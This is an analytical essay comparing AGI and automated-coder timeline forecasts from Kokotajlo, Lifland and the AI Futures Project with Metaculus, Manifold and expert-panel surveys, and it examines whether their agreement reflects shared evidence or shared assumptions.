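Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their AGI dates many times, before and after they had a model. The AI Futures Project collected their median dates from old posts and surveys. Some of the early figures are reconstructed from probabilities they gave at the time, and Kokotajlo's late-2020 figure is for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
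|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

At first the modelling brought Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts closer together. Lifland moved his from 2035 to 2032 in late 2024, partly because early versions of the April model gave earlier dates than he expected. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him that more remained to be done. The corrections then moved both forecasts to later dates later in 2025.

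In 2026 the group's main published date was for the Automated Coder, which comes before AGI.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early or mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Sources differ on Lifland's first date. The December announcement gives mid-2032, a year and a half later than his model's output, to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives early 2032 and reports that he moved to mid-2030 in the spring. Kokotajlo kept his model's median in December but widened the range on both sides, although he intuitively expected full coding automation in less than five years.

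According to AI Futures Project, one reason for the spring revision was that the new version of METR's time-horizon measure showed faster recent growth than the old one. Most of the remaining difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland came from the horizon they thought an Automated Coder needed. Lifland said in a comment at AI Futures Project that Kokotajlo's median was one year and his own was 125 years. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's moved the date from October 2028 to December 2029. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, it would have moved the date by more than two and a half years, so the faster-than-exponential curve and AI's help again removed much of the disagreement's effect on the date.

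### Coding speed-ups and revenue

Kokotajlo had said in December that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if good data existed. By August 2026 the group thought the data were good enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes a simple version of this method with three inputs. If programmers work *u* times as fast with AI as without it, the benefit from AI is *u* − 1, and the method assumes this benefit doubles at regular intervals.

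Kokotajlo estimated that the present speed-up was 2, that the Automated Coder required a speed-up of 20, and that the benefit, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubled every five months. The benefit then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model's median for the required speed-up was 32, but using that figure adds less than four months. By comparison, forecasters' guesses at the required time horizon had ranged from weeks to centuries.

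The present speed-up is harder to estimate. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times. If the true speed-up in August was 1.2 times, the method gives May 2029 instead of May 2028, and at 1.04 it gives spring 2030.

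The doubling time came largely from the same Anthropic surveys. Employees' estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the benefit had doubled about every two months. Part of that rise came from an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for it lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argued that if employees always exaggerate by the same amount, their estimates would distort the level of the benefit but not its growth. This is right as long as their exaggeration hasn't grown as the models improved, which nobody has checked.

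The other new method used revenue. AI Futures Project had tried a crude version in December, which assumed that AGI arrives when AI companies earn most of the world's income. Revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this some weight but noted that every earlier technology boom had levelled off and that nobody knows how much revenue would mean AGI. In August it instead used revenue as another way to estimate the effective compute that the Automated Coder needs.

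The three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue, gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. But each method is used only to estimate the effective compute needed for full coding automation. The rest of the model, including the growth of computing power and AI's effect on research, is the same in all three, so an error there would affect all three dates.

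Each forecaster chose their own weights for combining the methods. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The intervals start only five months apart, and differ mainly because Lifland thought it much more likely that progress would stall for decades. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029.

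### The November 2026 forecasts

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's report on AI research at Anthropic. From that report, they calculated that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

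Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires raising employees' productivity by a much larger factor, because progress also depends on computing power.

The group tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
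| Extend the growth in self-reported speed-ups from AI | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming AI can keep accelerating software progress without more chips | during 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

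The last method gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. It keeps the old assumptions and discards every simulation that doesn't reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, leaving a small group in which AI improves unusually fast. In most of those, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. Requiring the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May gives a later date, because it removes many of the simulations in which AI improves fastest.

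The straight-line forecast also gives 2027, even though it leaves out any further acceleration from automation, so the conclusion depends less on the details of the AI Futures Model. It still depends on METR's estimate for a single company, and METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic from all causes was 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, most of the surprise disappears. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main result. They had not worked out why their August model was so far off.

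All of the forecasters now think SAR will more likely than not arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, although the group is calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

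## How large is the gap once the events are matched?

When the dates refer to roughly the same event, Metaculus's date for AGI was within about 15 months of the average of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates in early 2025, January 2026 and late 2026. The crowd's date was at first earlier than the two forecasters' average and is now later, and the gap didn't close steadily. Larger panels of AI researchers and superforecasters give dates roughly 15 to 25 years later still, and definitions explain only part of that difference.

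### From a coder to a machine that builds a model car

Comparing a coder date with the Metaculus strong question requires adding the lag from the coder to TED-AI (the AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work), plus any delay from the question's two extra requirements, robotics and a public announcement.

Estimates of the lag between automated coding and AGI vary widely even within one research group. In April 2025 Lifland added a year to his coder date, which gave 2031 for AGI. In January 2026 his model put the Automated Coder in late 2030 and TED-AI about five and a half years later, in about mid-2036. The TED-AI date is inferred from AI Futures Project's report that Lifland's own median, January 2035, was a year and a half earlier than the model's. Lifland's own dates for the two milestones were only two and a half years apart. He thought the model was too slow at this stage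 because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo's dates were about a year apart.

Nobody has data on this stage, so the forecasters adjust it by judgement. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years, and Lifland raised it to 60%. In August 2026 Halstead capped the lag at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, giving each option an equal chance.

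Waiting for a public announcement probably adds little to the gap. According to AI Futures Project, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. A company might hide a system for longer if the system gave it a large lead over rivals, but probably not for years.

The delay caused by robotics is harder to estimate, because none of these forecasters has published a figure for it. Comparing Manifold with Metaculus gives a rough idea. In early 2025, Manifold's yes-or-no markets on AI that can do any intellectual task implied a median in early 2028, about two years before Metaculus's date. The two platforms had different participants, so robotics may account for less than the full two years.

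The other comparison uses only Metaculus forecasts. In October 2026 its forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027, and on a separate question they put the wait from weak AGI to superintelligence at 28 months. Together these give January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the site's date for the strong question. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that superintelligence will exist before any AI has publicly met the strong question's requirement to build a model car. The estimate is rough, since only 357 people answered the question about the wait and their middle 50% of probability ran from eight months to almost ten years. But superintelligence is more demanding than TED-AI, so on these figures the strong question would resolve at least ten months after TED-AI.

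An allowance of 18 months is therefore reasonable, though it could be too large. 80,000 Hours points out that the strong question is too strict about robotics but too lenient about everything else, since it doesn't test whether an AI can work on long projects or have new scientific ideas. A system might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. If robots improve quickly, the question could resolve before TED-AI arrives.

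Matching the events reverses the comparison for Lifland's January 2026 forecasts. His date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, more than a year before Metaculus's November 2033. His date for TED-AI was January 2035, and adding 18 months for robotics and publicity gives mid-2036, over two and a half years later than the crowd's date for the same event.

### The gap at three moments

The table instead subtracts 18 months from the Metaculus date, so that every row refers to AI that can do mental work at the level of top experts. Where a forecast gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does in its charts.

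| | Early 2025 | January 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus strong question | April 2030 | November 2033 | April 2030 |
| The same, less 18 months | October 2028 | May 2032 | October 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | August 2027 to September 2028 (whole group) |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | as above |
| Crowd compared with Kokotajlo | 0.3 years later | 1.4 years later | 0.1 to 1.2 years later |
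| Crowd compared with Lifland | 2.7 years earlier | 2.6 years earlier | as above |

The late 2026 dates are approximate because Lifland and colleagues gave their chances of TED-AI before 2028, which ranged from 35% to 65%, rather than medians. If the monthly chance of TED-AI stays constant from November 2026, 35% implies a median in September 2028 and 65% implies August 2027. The monthly chance is probably lower at first, since a Superhuman AI Researcher has to come before TED-AI, so the true medians may be a little later.

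An error in the robotics allowance moves every gap by the same amount. With no allowance, the crowd's forecast in late 2026 is 1.6 to 2.7 years later than those of the AI Futures Project's forecasters. With a three-year allowance, it is earlier than all of theirs.

The comparison also covers only two modellers, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Jurkovic and FutureSearch contributed to the April 2025 forecast but gave dates only for a superhuman coder, 2028 and 2033 respectively. If each had added a year, as Lifland did, their AGI dates would have been 2029 and 2034, and FutureSearch's would have been almost six years later than the matched Metaculus date. In early 2025, then, the crowd agreed with the middle of the group of modellers but not with its later end.

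The choice of crowd figure matters as much. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined figure from Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Metaculus's strong question alone was then at 2033. Using the combined figure leaves almost no gap with Kokotajlo, whose date was December 2030, and a gap of more than four years with Lifland.

January 2026 is the best time to compare the two compute-centric models with the crowd, because the AI Futures Project had just worked out current dates for both. With its median settings, GATE gives 2034, which is earlier than a simple projection of compute growth suggests. GATE's tasks include physical work, so its date can be compared with Metaculus's November 2033 without an allowance for robotics, and the two are less than a year apart. Davidson's model, updated for faster growth in computing power and better algorithms,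 gives the late 2020s or early 2030s for cognitive work, at most a few years before the matched crowd date of May 2032.

METR's simpler model gave 2032 for an event closer to a Superhuman AI Researcher than to TED-AI. Any lag between that event and AGI puts the model's equivalent AGI date later than the crowd's.

### Did the dates converge?

Davidson's model is the clearest case of real convergence. In 2023 its median was 2043, while the forecast on Metaculus's strong question was October 2031, or April 2030 after the robotics allowance, which left a gap of about 13 years. By the end of 2025 the gap had shrunk to a few years at most, although the event the model forecasts had not changed. Nearly all of the movement came from the model's updated growth rates.

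The AI 2027 forecasters and the crowd show no such trend. Both moved their dates later during 2025, Metaculus by 43 months, Lifland by 42 and Kokotajlo by 29. This looked like agreement, but the crowd's gap with Lifland stayed almost the same, and its gap with Kokotajlo grew by about a year.

The gap grew again in the first half of 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their TED-AI dates about 18 months earlier, to around June 2029 and July 2033 respectively, according to the AI Futures Project. The Metaculus date hardly moved until after June. At that point the matched crowd date, August 2031, was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's and almost two years earlier than Lifland's.

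The crowd and the model authors ended up about a year apart or less after the model authors moved their forecast to 2027 in November. Most of the crowd's movement came before that announcement. If the crowd had stayed where it was in June, the gap would have been three to four years. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts also came closer to each other than at any time since they began forecasting AGI together. Their medians had been three years apart in April 2025 and four in January 2026.

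Before then, some forecasts appeared to agree because they gave the same year for different events. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, the same year as the Metaculus median. But that coder would have needed another year to become AGI, and perhaps 18 months more to satisfy the strong question. For the same event, his forecast was nearly three years later than the crowd's.

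The same coincidence appeared between two modellers that August. ryan_greenblatt extrapolated from a doubling time of 170 days and found that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, or August 2029. ryan_greenblatt thought AI research might start to speed up substantially at that point. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then the end of 2029, only four months later, but by that date the speed-up would already have produced AI better than the top experts.

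### How firm the late 2026 match is

The present agreement depends heavily on METR's report about Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the report concerns only automating AI research. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI will automate that research, but think it will then lack data from other fields, such as medicine or management. METR's evidence does not address that data problem. If they are right, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 and TED-AI many years later.

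Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the opposite view of this lag. He expects TED-AI or superintelligence to follow soon after an AI can take over AI research, because that AI would quickly build better AI. But he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He therefore disagrees with the group more about when the process starts than about how long it takes.

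Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, also doubts the estimate that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. To explain most of the acceleration by AI's help alone, he had assumed that each researcher worked about seven times as fast. He calculates that Anthropic would then rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, and he thinks few of its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. This implies they work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

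That figure probably understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable assistant and the question did not ask about working without AI. Tadepalli himself expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher. He also suggests that Anthropic gave its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments, which would account for part of the acceleration. If these objections hold, the group might return to roughly its August dates. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. His April dates imply a three-year lag between the Automated Coder and AGI, which would put AGI in early 2033, more than four years after the matched crowd date.

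A remaining mismatch affects the comparison in the other direction, because the AI Futures Project now assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas Metaculus forecasters have to allow for that possibility. If they give a 20% chance to a slowdown long enough to push AGI past their median, excluding it would make the probability of arrival by any earlier date a quarter higher. The date by which they now give AGI a 40% chance of arriving would then become the median. In October 2026, that date was about a year before the published median. Taking another year off the matched crowd date gives October 2027, which is within the range of the AI Futures Project's forecasters.

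### Similar medians with different risks

The spread of a forecast matters to anyone who has to plan for AGI arriving very soon or very late. The table shows estimates of the chance that AGI arrives before 2028 and the chance that it arrives after 2040, based on the published percentiles and assuming the yearly chance is constant between them. The Metaculus rows are for the strong question, with no allowance for robotics.

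| Forecast | Event | Median | Before 2028 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | Strong question | April 2030 | 35% | 20% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Strong question | June 2033 | 20% | 30% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | mid-2032 | 15% | 40% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | 55% | under 10% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | 35% | 15% |
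| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | 20% | 30% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Strong question | November 2030 | 20% | 15% |

Lifland's median and the Metaculus crowd's were less than a year apart in the second half of 2026. But Lifland put about twice as much probability on dates after 2040, even though his event is much easier to achieve. In this respect the crowd's forecast is now more like Halstead's than Lifland's.

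Halstead deliberately widened his forecast. His model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. In AI Futures Project's August update he lowered these to 60% and 80%, because the model seemed too confident. Kokotajlo had made a similar change to his AGI forecast in December 2025, giving a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. In October 2025 the Metaculus crowd had given a 25% chance that AGI would come after June 2045. So Kokotajlo and the crowd disagreed more about the chance of a very long wait than their medians suggest.

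In late 2026, the gap between the forecasts for the period before 2028 depends on how the events are matched. The crowd gave the strong question about a 20% chance of resolving before 2028, well below the 35% to 65% that the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave TED-AI. If the strong question resolves 18 months after TED-AI arrives, the crowd's implied chance of TED-AI before 2028 equals the chance it gave the question of resolving before mid-2029, about 38%. That is within the forecasters' range, but near the bottom.

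In early 2025, Manifold's prices implied a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, while Metaculus gave about 35% on its own question. The robotics allowance raises the Metaculus figure to around 45%, so nearly all of the gap could come from differences in how the two questions define AGI.

### The groups that expect a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most recent large set of later AGI dates. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

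LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

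These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. With that chance included, the overall median falls at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which for the experts is around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but a comparison with Metaculus should use it because the Metaculus median also covers outcomes in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

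In June 2026 the Metaculus median was February 2033. The median for LEAP's experts was 17 years later on the conditional date and about 24 years later on the overall one. The forecasts hardly overlap, since the Metaculus forecast had three-quarters of its probability before June 2041, while the overall chance given by LEAP's experts did not reach 25% until around 2042.

Differences in definition may explain some of this gap. TED-AI is a better comparison for LEAP's AGI than the model car, because neither TED-AI nor LEAP's AGI requires robotics. LEAP's bar is lower in one respect, since a 90th-percentile professional is easier to beat than a top expert. It is higher in others, including the price limit, a commercial release and a majority vote. The price limit seems unlikely to add much delay, since Redwood Research found costs near 3% of human pay on tasks around a model's time horizon. A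 release might take months. Getting half of a diverse panel to agree that AI beats professionals in *every* desk job could take years, especially if AI is slower to master a few occupations.

If all of this added five years, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April dates for TED-AI would move from June 2029 and July 2033 to mid-2034 and mid-2038. The LEAP experts' date would still be about 12 to 16 years later, even assuming AGI arrives this century. The difference in definitions could explain the whole gap with Lifland only if the extra requirements took almost 17 years to meet after AI had matched the top experts.

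Much of the remaining gap is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The panel also expects slower progress on METR's benchmark. On average, Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter by 2040 about as much as electricity has, and another 35% that it would matter as much as agriculture or even the rise of humans, so the disagreement doesn't come from a belief that AI is unimportant. Many of them seem to expect a very large effect without an AI that can replace every professional.

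The survey also predates most of the crowd's move in 2026. Panels of this kind have so far changed their views only a little on the broad question of how important AI will be in 2040. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating on a ten-point scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The 2023 survey, with median forecasts of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, is harder to interpret. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led it, and thousands of published AI researchers answered. They gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s. In 2023, the forecast on Metaculus's strong question was October 2031, about 15 years before the survey's median for tasks. Doing every task is a far broader achievement than passing the Metaculus question's four tests, so the difference in definition could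 explain much of that gap.

But the wording also affected the answers in ways that the definitions don't justify. Respondents did not put the chance of automating all occupations at even 20% until 2079. As 80,000 Hours notes, occupations are bundles of tasks, so a 69-year difference between the medians for all tasks and all occupations makes little sense. Some respondents may have thought that people would keep certain jobs, such as the priesthood, for reasons other than ability. The median date for all tasks had also moved 13 years closer in the year since the previous survey.

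One of the survey's narrower questions more closely matches the recent models. It asked about AI that can do the job of an AI researcher, and the median answers were a 5% chance by 2033 and 10% by 2043. These are hard to reconcile with a 50% chance that AI can do every task by 2047, because AI research is one of those tasks. They are also very far from the AI Futures Project's view that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is somewhat harder than doing an ordinary researcher's job, so the difference in definitions makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. Three years of progress since the survey may explain some of the disagreement.

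## Does the agreement come from shared evidence or shared assumptions?

Four forecasts that give the same year are strong evidence only if they could have gone wrong separately. Suppose *n* forecasts have errors of equal variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

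Four forecasts count as four if *r* is zero, but as only about 1.2 (4 ÷ 3.4) if *r* is 0.8. Adding more forecasts of the same kind then hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, or 1.25.

If forecasts are typically five years off, the average of four independent ones would be off by about two and a half years, but the average of four whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 would be off by about 4.6. Those four would share most of their error, so any two of them would typically differ by only about three years, compared with seven for independent forecasts. The matched dates of the crowd, Kokotajlo and Lifland have mostly been less than three years apart since early 2025. Gaps that small could mean that the forecasts are all nearly right or that they share a large error.

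Nobody can measure *r* for AGI dates, since that would take many similar forecasts with known outcomes. The best substitute is to look at how the forecasters reached their dates. Shared evidence and shared assumptions both raise *r*, but shared assumptions are more worrying because they can be harder to check. METR or somebody else can repeat METR's measurements to see if they are wrong. But if all the forecasters wrongly assume that an AI good at programming will soon be good at management, they may not find out until such an AI tries to manage something.

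### Who influences whom

The clearest links between the models are shared inputs. AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and the simple task-length forecasts all use METR's time horizons, while Davidson's model and GATE both took their compute requirement from Cotra's Bio Anchors report. Cotra now works at METR, and Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes how METR's results made her January forecasts for software engineering look much too conservative about a month later. The two families of models still have different main inputs, so a mistake about how much computation the brain does would distort Davidson's date without affecting METR's graph.

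Some forecasters also adjust their inputs towards one another's opinions. In August 2026, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt when he assumed that the benefit programmers get from AI doubles every five months instead of every three and a half. The longer doubling time moves his date for the Automated Coder from November 2027 to May 2028 in AI Futures Project's simple version of the calculation.

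But even close colleagues can keep disagreeing. Kokotajlo and Lifland shared a model and data and talked regularly, yet their dates for the Automated Coder were still two years apart. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that their dates had not drawn closer together, Lifland conceded that this was "somewhat concerning".

The description of Manifold's main AGI market refers traders to a Metaculus question for its criteria and cites that question's median, July 2028, so traders can see another crowd's date before they bet. Seeing it may affect the price, though this isn't established. Traders clearly don't just copy the date, since the same page showed an expected year of 2032.

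One trader in that market averaged three countdowns to AGI: Manifold's 6.1 years, 3.3 years from another website, and 0.6 years extrapolated from a third. The result was three years and four months. Another trader objected that Manifold's figure should already reflect the other sources. If it does, the average counts some of the evidence twice.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides a written example of forecasters drawing on earlier forecasts. Its 169 participants worked in teams and recorded their reasons. Rose Hadshar, who analysed the results with the institute, quotes one team that cited both Cotra and Metaculus and suggested it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question closely. The same team noted that the median on the Metaculus weak question had moved six years closer that year.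 This advice had a limited effect on the tournament as a whole. The superforecasters' median date for an AI passing tests much like those in the Metaculus strong question, but without the model car task, was 2060, while the Metaculus date was then 2040.

Several other links are plausible but unproven:

- The AI Futures Project's November update appears among the key factors on the Metaculus strong question, but nobody has shown that it changed the forecast.
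- A professional forecaster for Metaculus comments on AI Futures Project's posts and has used their own expectations of an AI pause in forecasts for the site. That establishes contact between the two groups, though not that the model changed anyone's date.
- In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders put about 70% of the probability on a doubling time below four and a half months. They evidently follow METR's trend, but may not use it when they bet on AGI.
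- *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* mentions an allegation that Kokotajlo described AI 2027 as based on Cotra's model. The published forecast relies on time horizons and benchmarks, so any debt to Bio Anchors is probably in the general approach.

Deference was common among people who follow these debates closely. In *Deference on AI timelines*, a survey of 91 users of two online forums in October 2022, respondents most often said they relied on their own judgement or on Cotra's, and each of these answers was at least twice as common as any of the rest. The respondents were volunteers, and ChatGPT had not yet come out, so the survey is weak evidence about forecasters today.

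*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to distinguish a date they worked out themselves from one they adopted because they trust somebody. A forecaster in the discussion of Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* does something similar, giving odds closer to their independent view to avoid "deference cascades", in which people copy one another until a few opinions look like many. Their median would be somewhat later if they took other people's views into account.

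### What the forecasts take for granted

Forecasters can reach similar dates without copying anyone if they make the same assumptions about how AI will develop.

| Assumption | Compute-centric models | Task-length extrapolation | AI Futures Model | Metaculus and Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | Yes, with limits on spending and research | Yes | Yes, with slower growth in computing power later | Left to each forecaster |
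| Coding skill carries over to AI research | No separate step | Only if the date is for automated research | Partly: research taste has its own trend | Left to each forecaster |
| Skill at AI research carries over to other work | No separate step: enough compute automates every task | Only if the date is for AGI | Yes, for TED-AI | Left to each forecaster |
| Automation speeds up progress | Davidson: directly. GATE: through a richer economy | No | Yes | Left to each forecaster |
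| Nobody deliberately slows AI down | Implicitly | Implicitly | Yes, explicitly since August 2026 | No |

In August, Lifland and Halstead drew on early results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests AI's research taste, to estimate how quickly that taste improves. The results suggested that Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts at choosing between research ideas on tasks with checkable answers. This is some evidence for the step from coding to AI research, but much weaker evidence for the step from AI research to medicine, law or management.

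While some other forecasts predict that coding will lead to medicine, the compute-centric models from Davidson and the GATE team assume that each kind of task becomes automatable at some amount of effective compute, including tasks that no AI has come close to doing. Both approaches could be wrong for the same reason, such as a lack of data on how people do those jobs.

The crowd's assumptions are harder to identify because Metaculus collects dates without requiring reasons. Votes on Metaculus's key factors show that participants consider possible interruptions to progress, such as war and regulation. They also seem less convinced than some modellers that AGI would transform the economy immediately. In October, the median Metaculus forecast for average annual world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4%, while GATE's default run had 23% growth in 2027, before full automation. Only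 35 people had answered the Metaculus growth question, so it is a rough guide to the assumptions of the 1,900 who answered the one on AGI.

### Do the crowd and the models move together?

If both groups respond to the same evidence, their dates should shift in the same direction soon after it appears. A shared mood could also cause this. In 2026, their dates moved together in some periods but not in others.

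| 2026 | Metaculus strong question | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| January | November 2033 | Kokotajlo: December 2030 for AGI. Lifland: January 2035 |
| 26 February | April 2033 | |
| 15 March | September 2032 | |
| April | | Both AGI dates about 18 months earlier |
| 20 June | February 2033 | |
| August | | Both Automated Coder dates about half a year earlier |
| 4 September | February 2033 | |
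| 26 October | November 2030 | |
| November | | Superhuman AI Researcher now more likely than not in 2027 |
| Early December | April 2030 | |

Both groups' dates moved earlier by more than a year between January and April. This is consistent with both responding to the same evidence, since METR had published its new time-horizon measure and programmers had spent months using much better agents. But seven months of the crowd's shift came between 26 February and 15 March, when the comment count on the Metaculus question stayed at 650, so that part of the shift may have come from a few people revising their forecasts.

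The crowd's and the modellers' forecasts then moved apart. By June the crowd's date was February 2033, five months later than in March. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog reported the same date on 4 September, almost three weeks after the modellers published their August update. If Metaculus forecasters were simply following the modellers, they were slow to do so.

The crowd's date then moved 27 months earlier in about seven weeks, before the modellers' November revision. GPT-6 Astra was one of the major developments in that period. In August, a reader asked whether Astra's coming release had influenced the modellers' forecast. One of the modellers said it had not, because they already expected a series of increasingly powerful models. The modellers' large revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. The two groups may therefore have reacted to different signs of the same progress.

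In 2025, the crowd and Lifland seem to have moved their forecasts later by almost the same amount for different reasons, rather than because of a common mood. The crowd was apparently disappointed by how poorly reasoning training transferred to other work, while Lifland's group was largely correcting its model.

Wiblin observes that opinion about AI has swung sharply since 2021, partly for reasons other than the technology itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose two to three times as fast after September 2024 as before, and Wiblin saw no sign of a slowdown in late 2025, when pessimism peaked. Forecasters relying on that index alone would have had little reason to move their dates more than three years later.

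Forecasters could reasonably have put more weight on poor transfer than on benchmark scores. A pessimistic mood can also be useful if it prompts people to look for mistakes, and the bugs in the AI 2027 model were real, however people felt about AI when they found them. So neither group was necessarily just following the mood when their dates moved in parallel in 2025. But their forecasts show that two dates can move by almost the same amount without both groups having learned the same thing about AI.

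### What happens when someone rejects an assumption?

If the dates depended mainly on the evidence, people who knew the evidence but rejected one assumption should still give similar dates. Some do, but others give dates decades later.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress. But he calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, sudden superintelligence is much less likely. The expected date of AGI changes less if the present rate of progress would soon produce AGI anyway.

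The AI Futures Project's models support that distinction. Removing AI's help with research moved the forecast date for automated coding back by about three years, and assuming a constant doubling time moved it back by about five. Those delays are large for someone planning for 2028, but the later dates still fall within the next decade or so.

Doubting that coding skill carries over can make a much larger difference. Wiblin identifies four disagreements between people who think superintelligence could arrive in 2028 and people who expect to wait another 15 to 25 years. They disagree about the range of skills an AI needs to do AI research alone, and about whether today's methods can produce abilities such as original insight and learning from few examples. They also disagree about how far training on checkable tasks improves other work, and how much a shortage of chips would limit a fully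 automated company. Someone can take the later side on all four without disputing METR's measurements or Anthropic's revenue.

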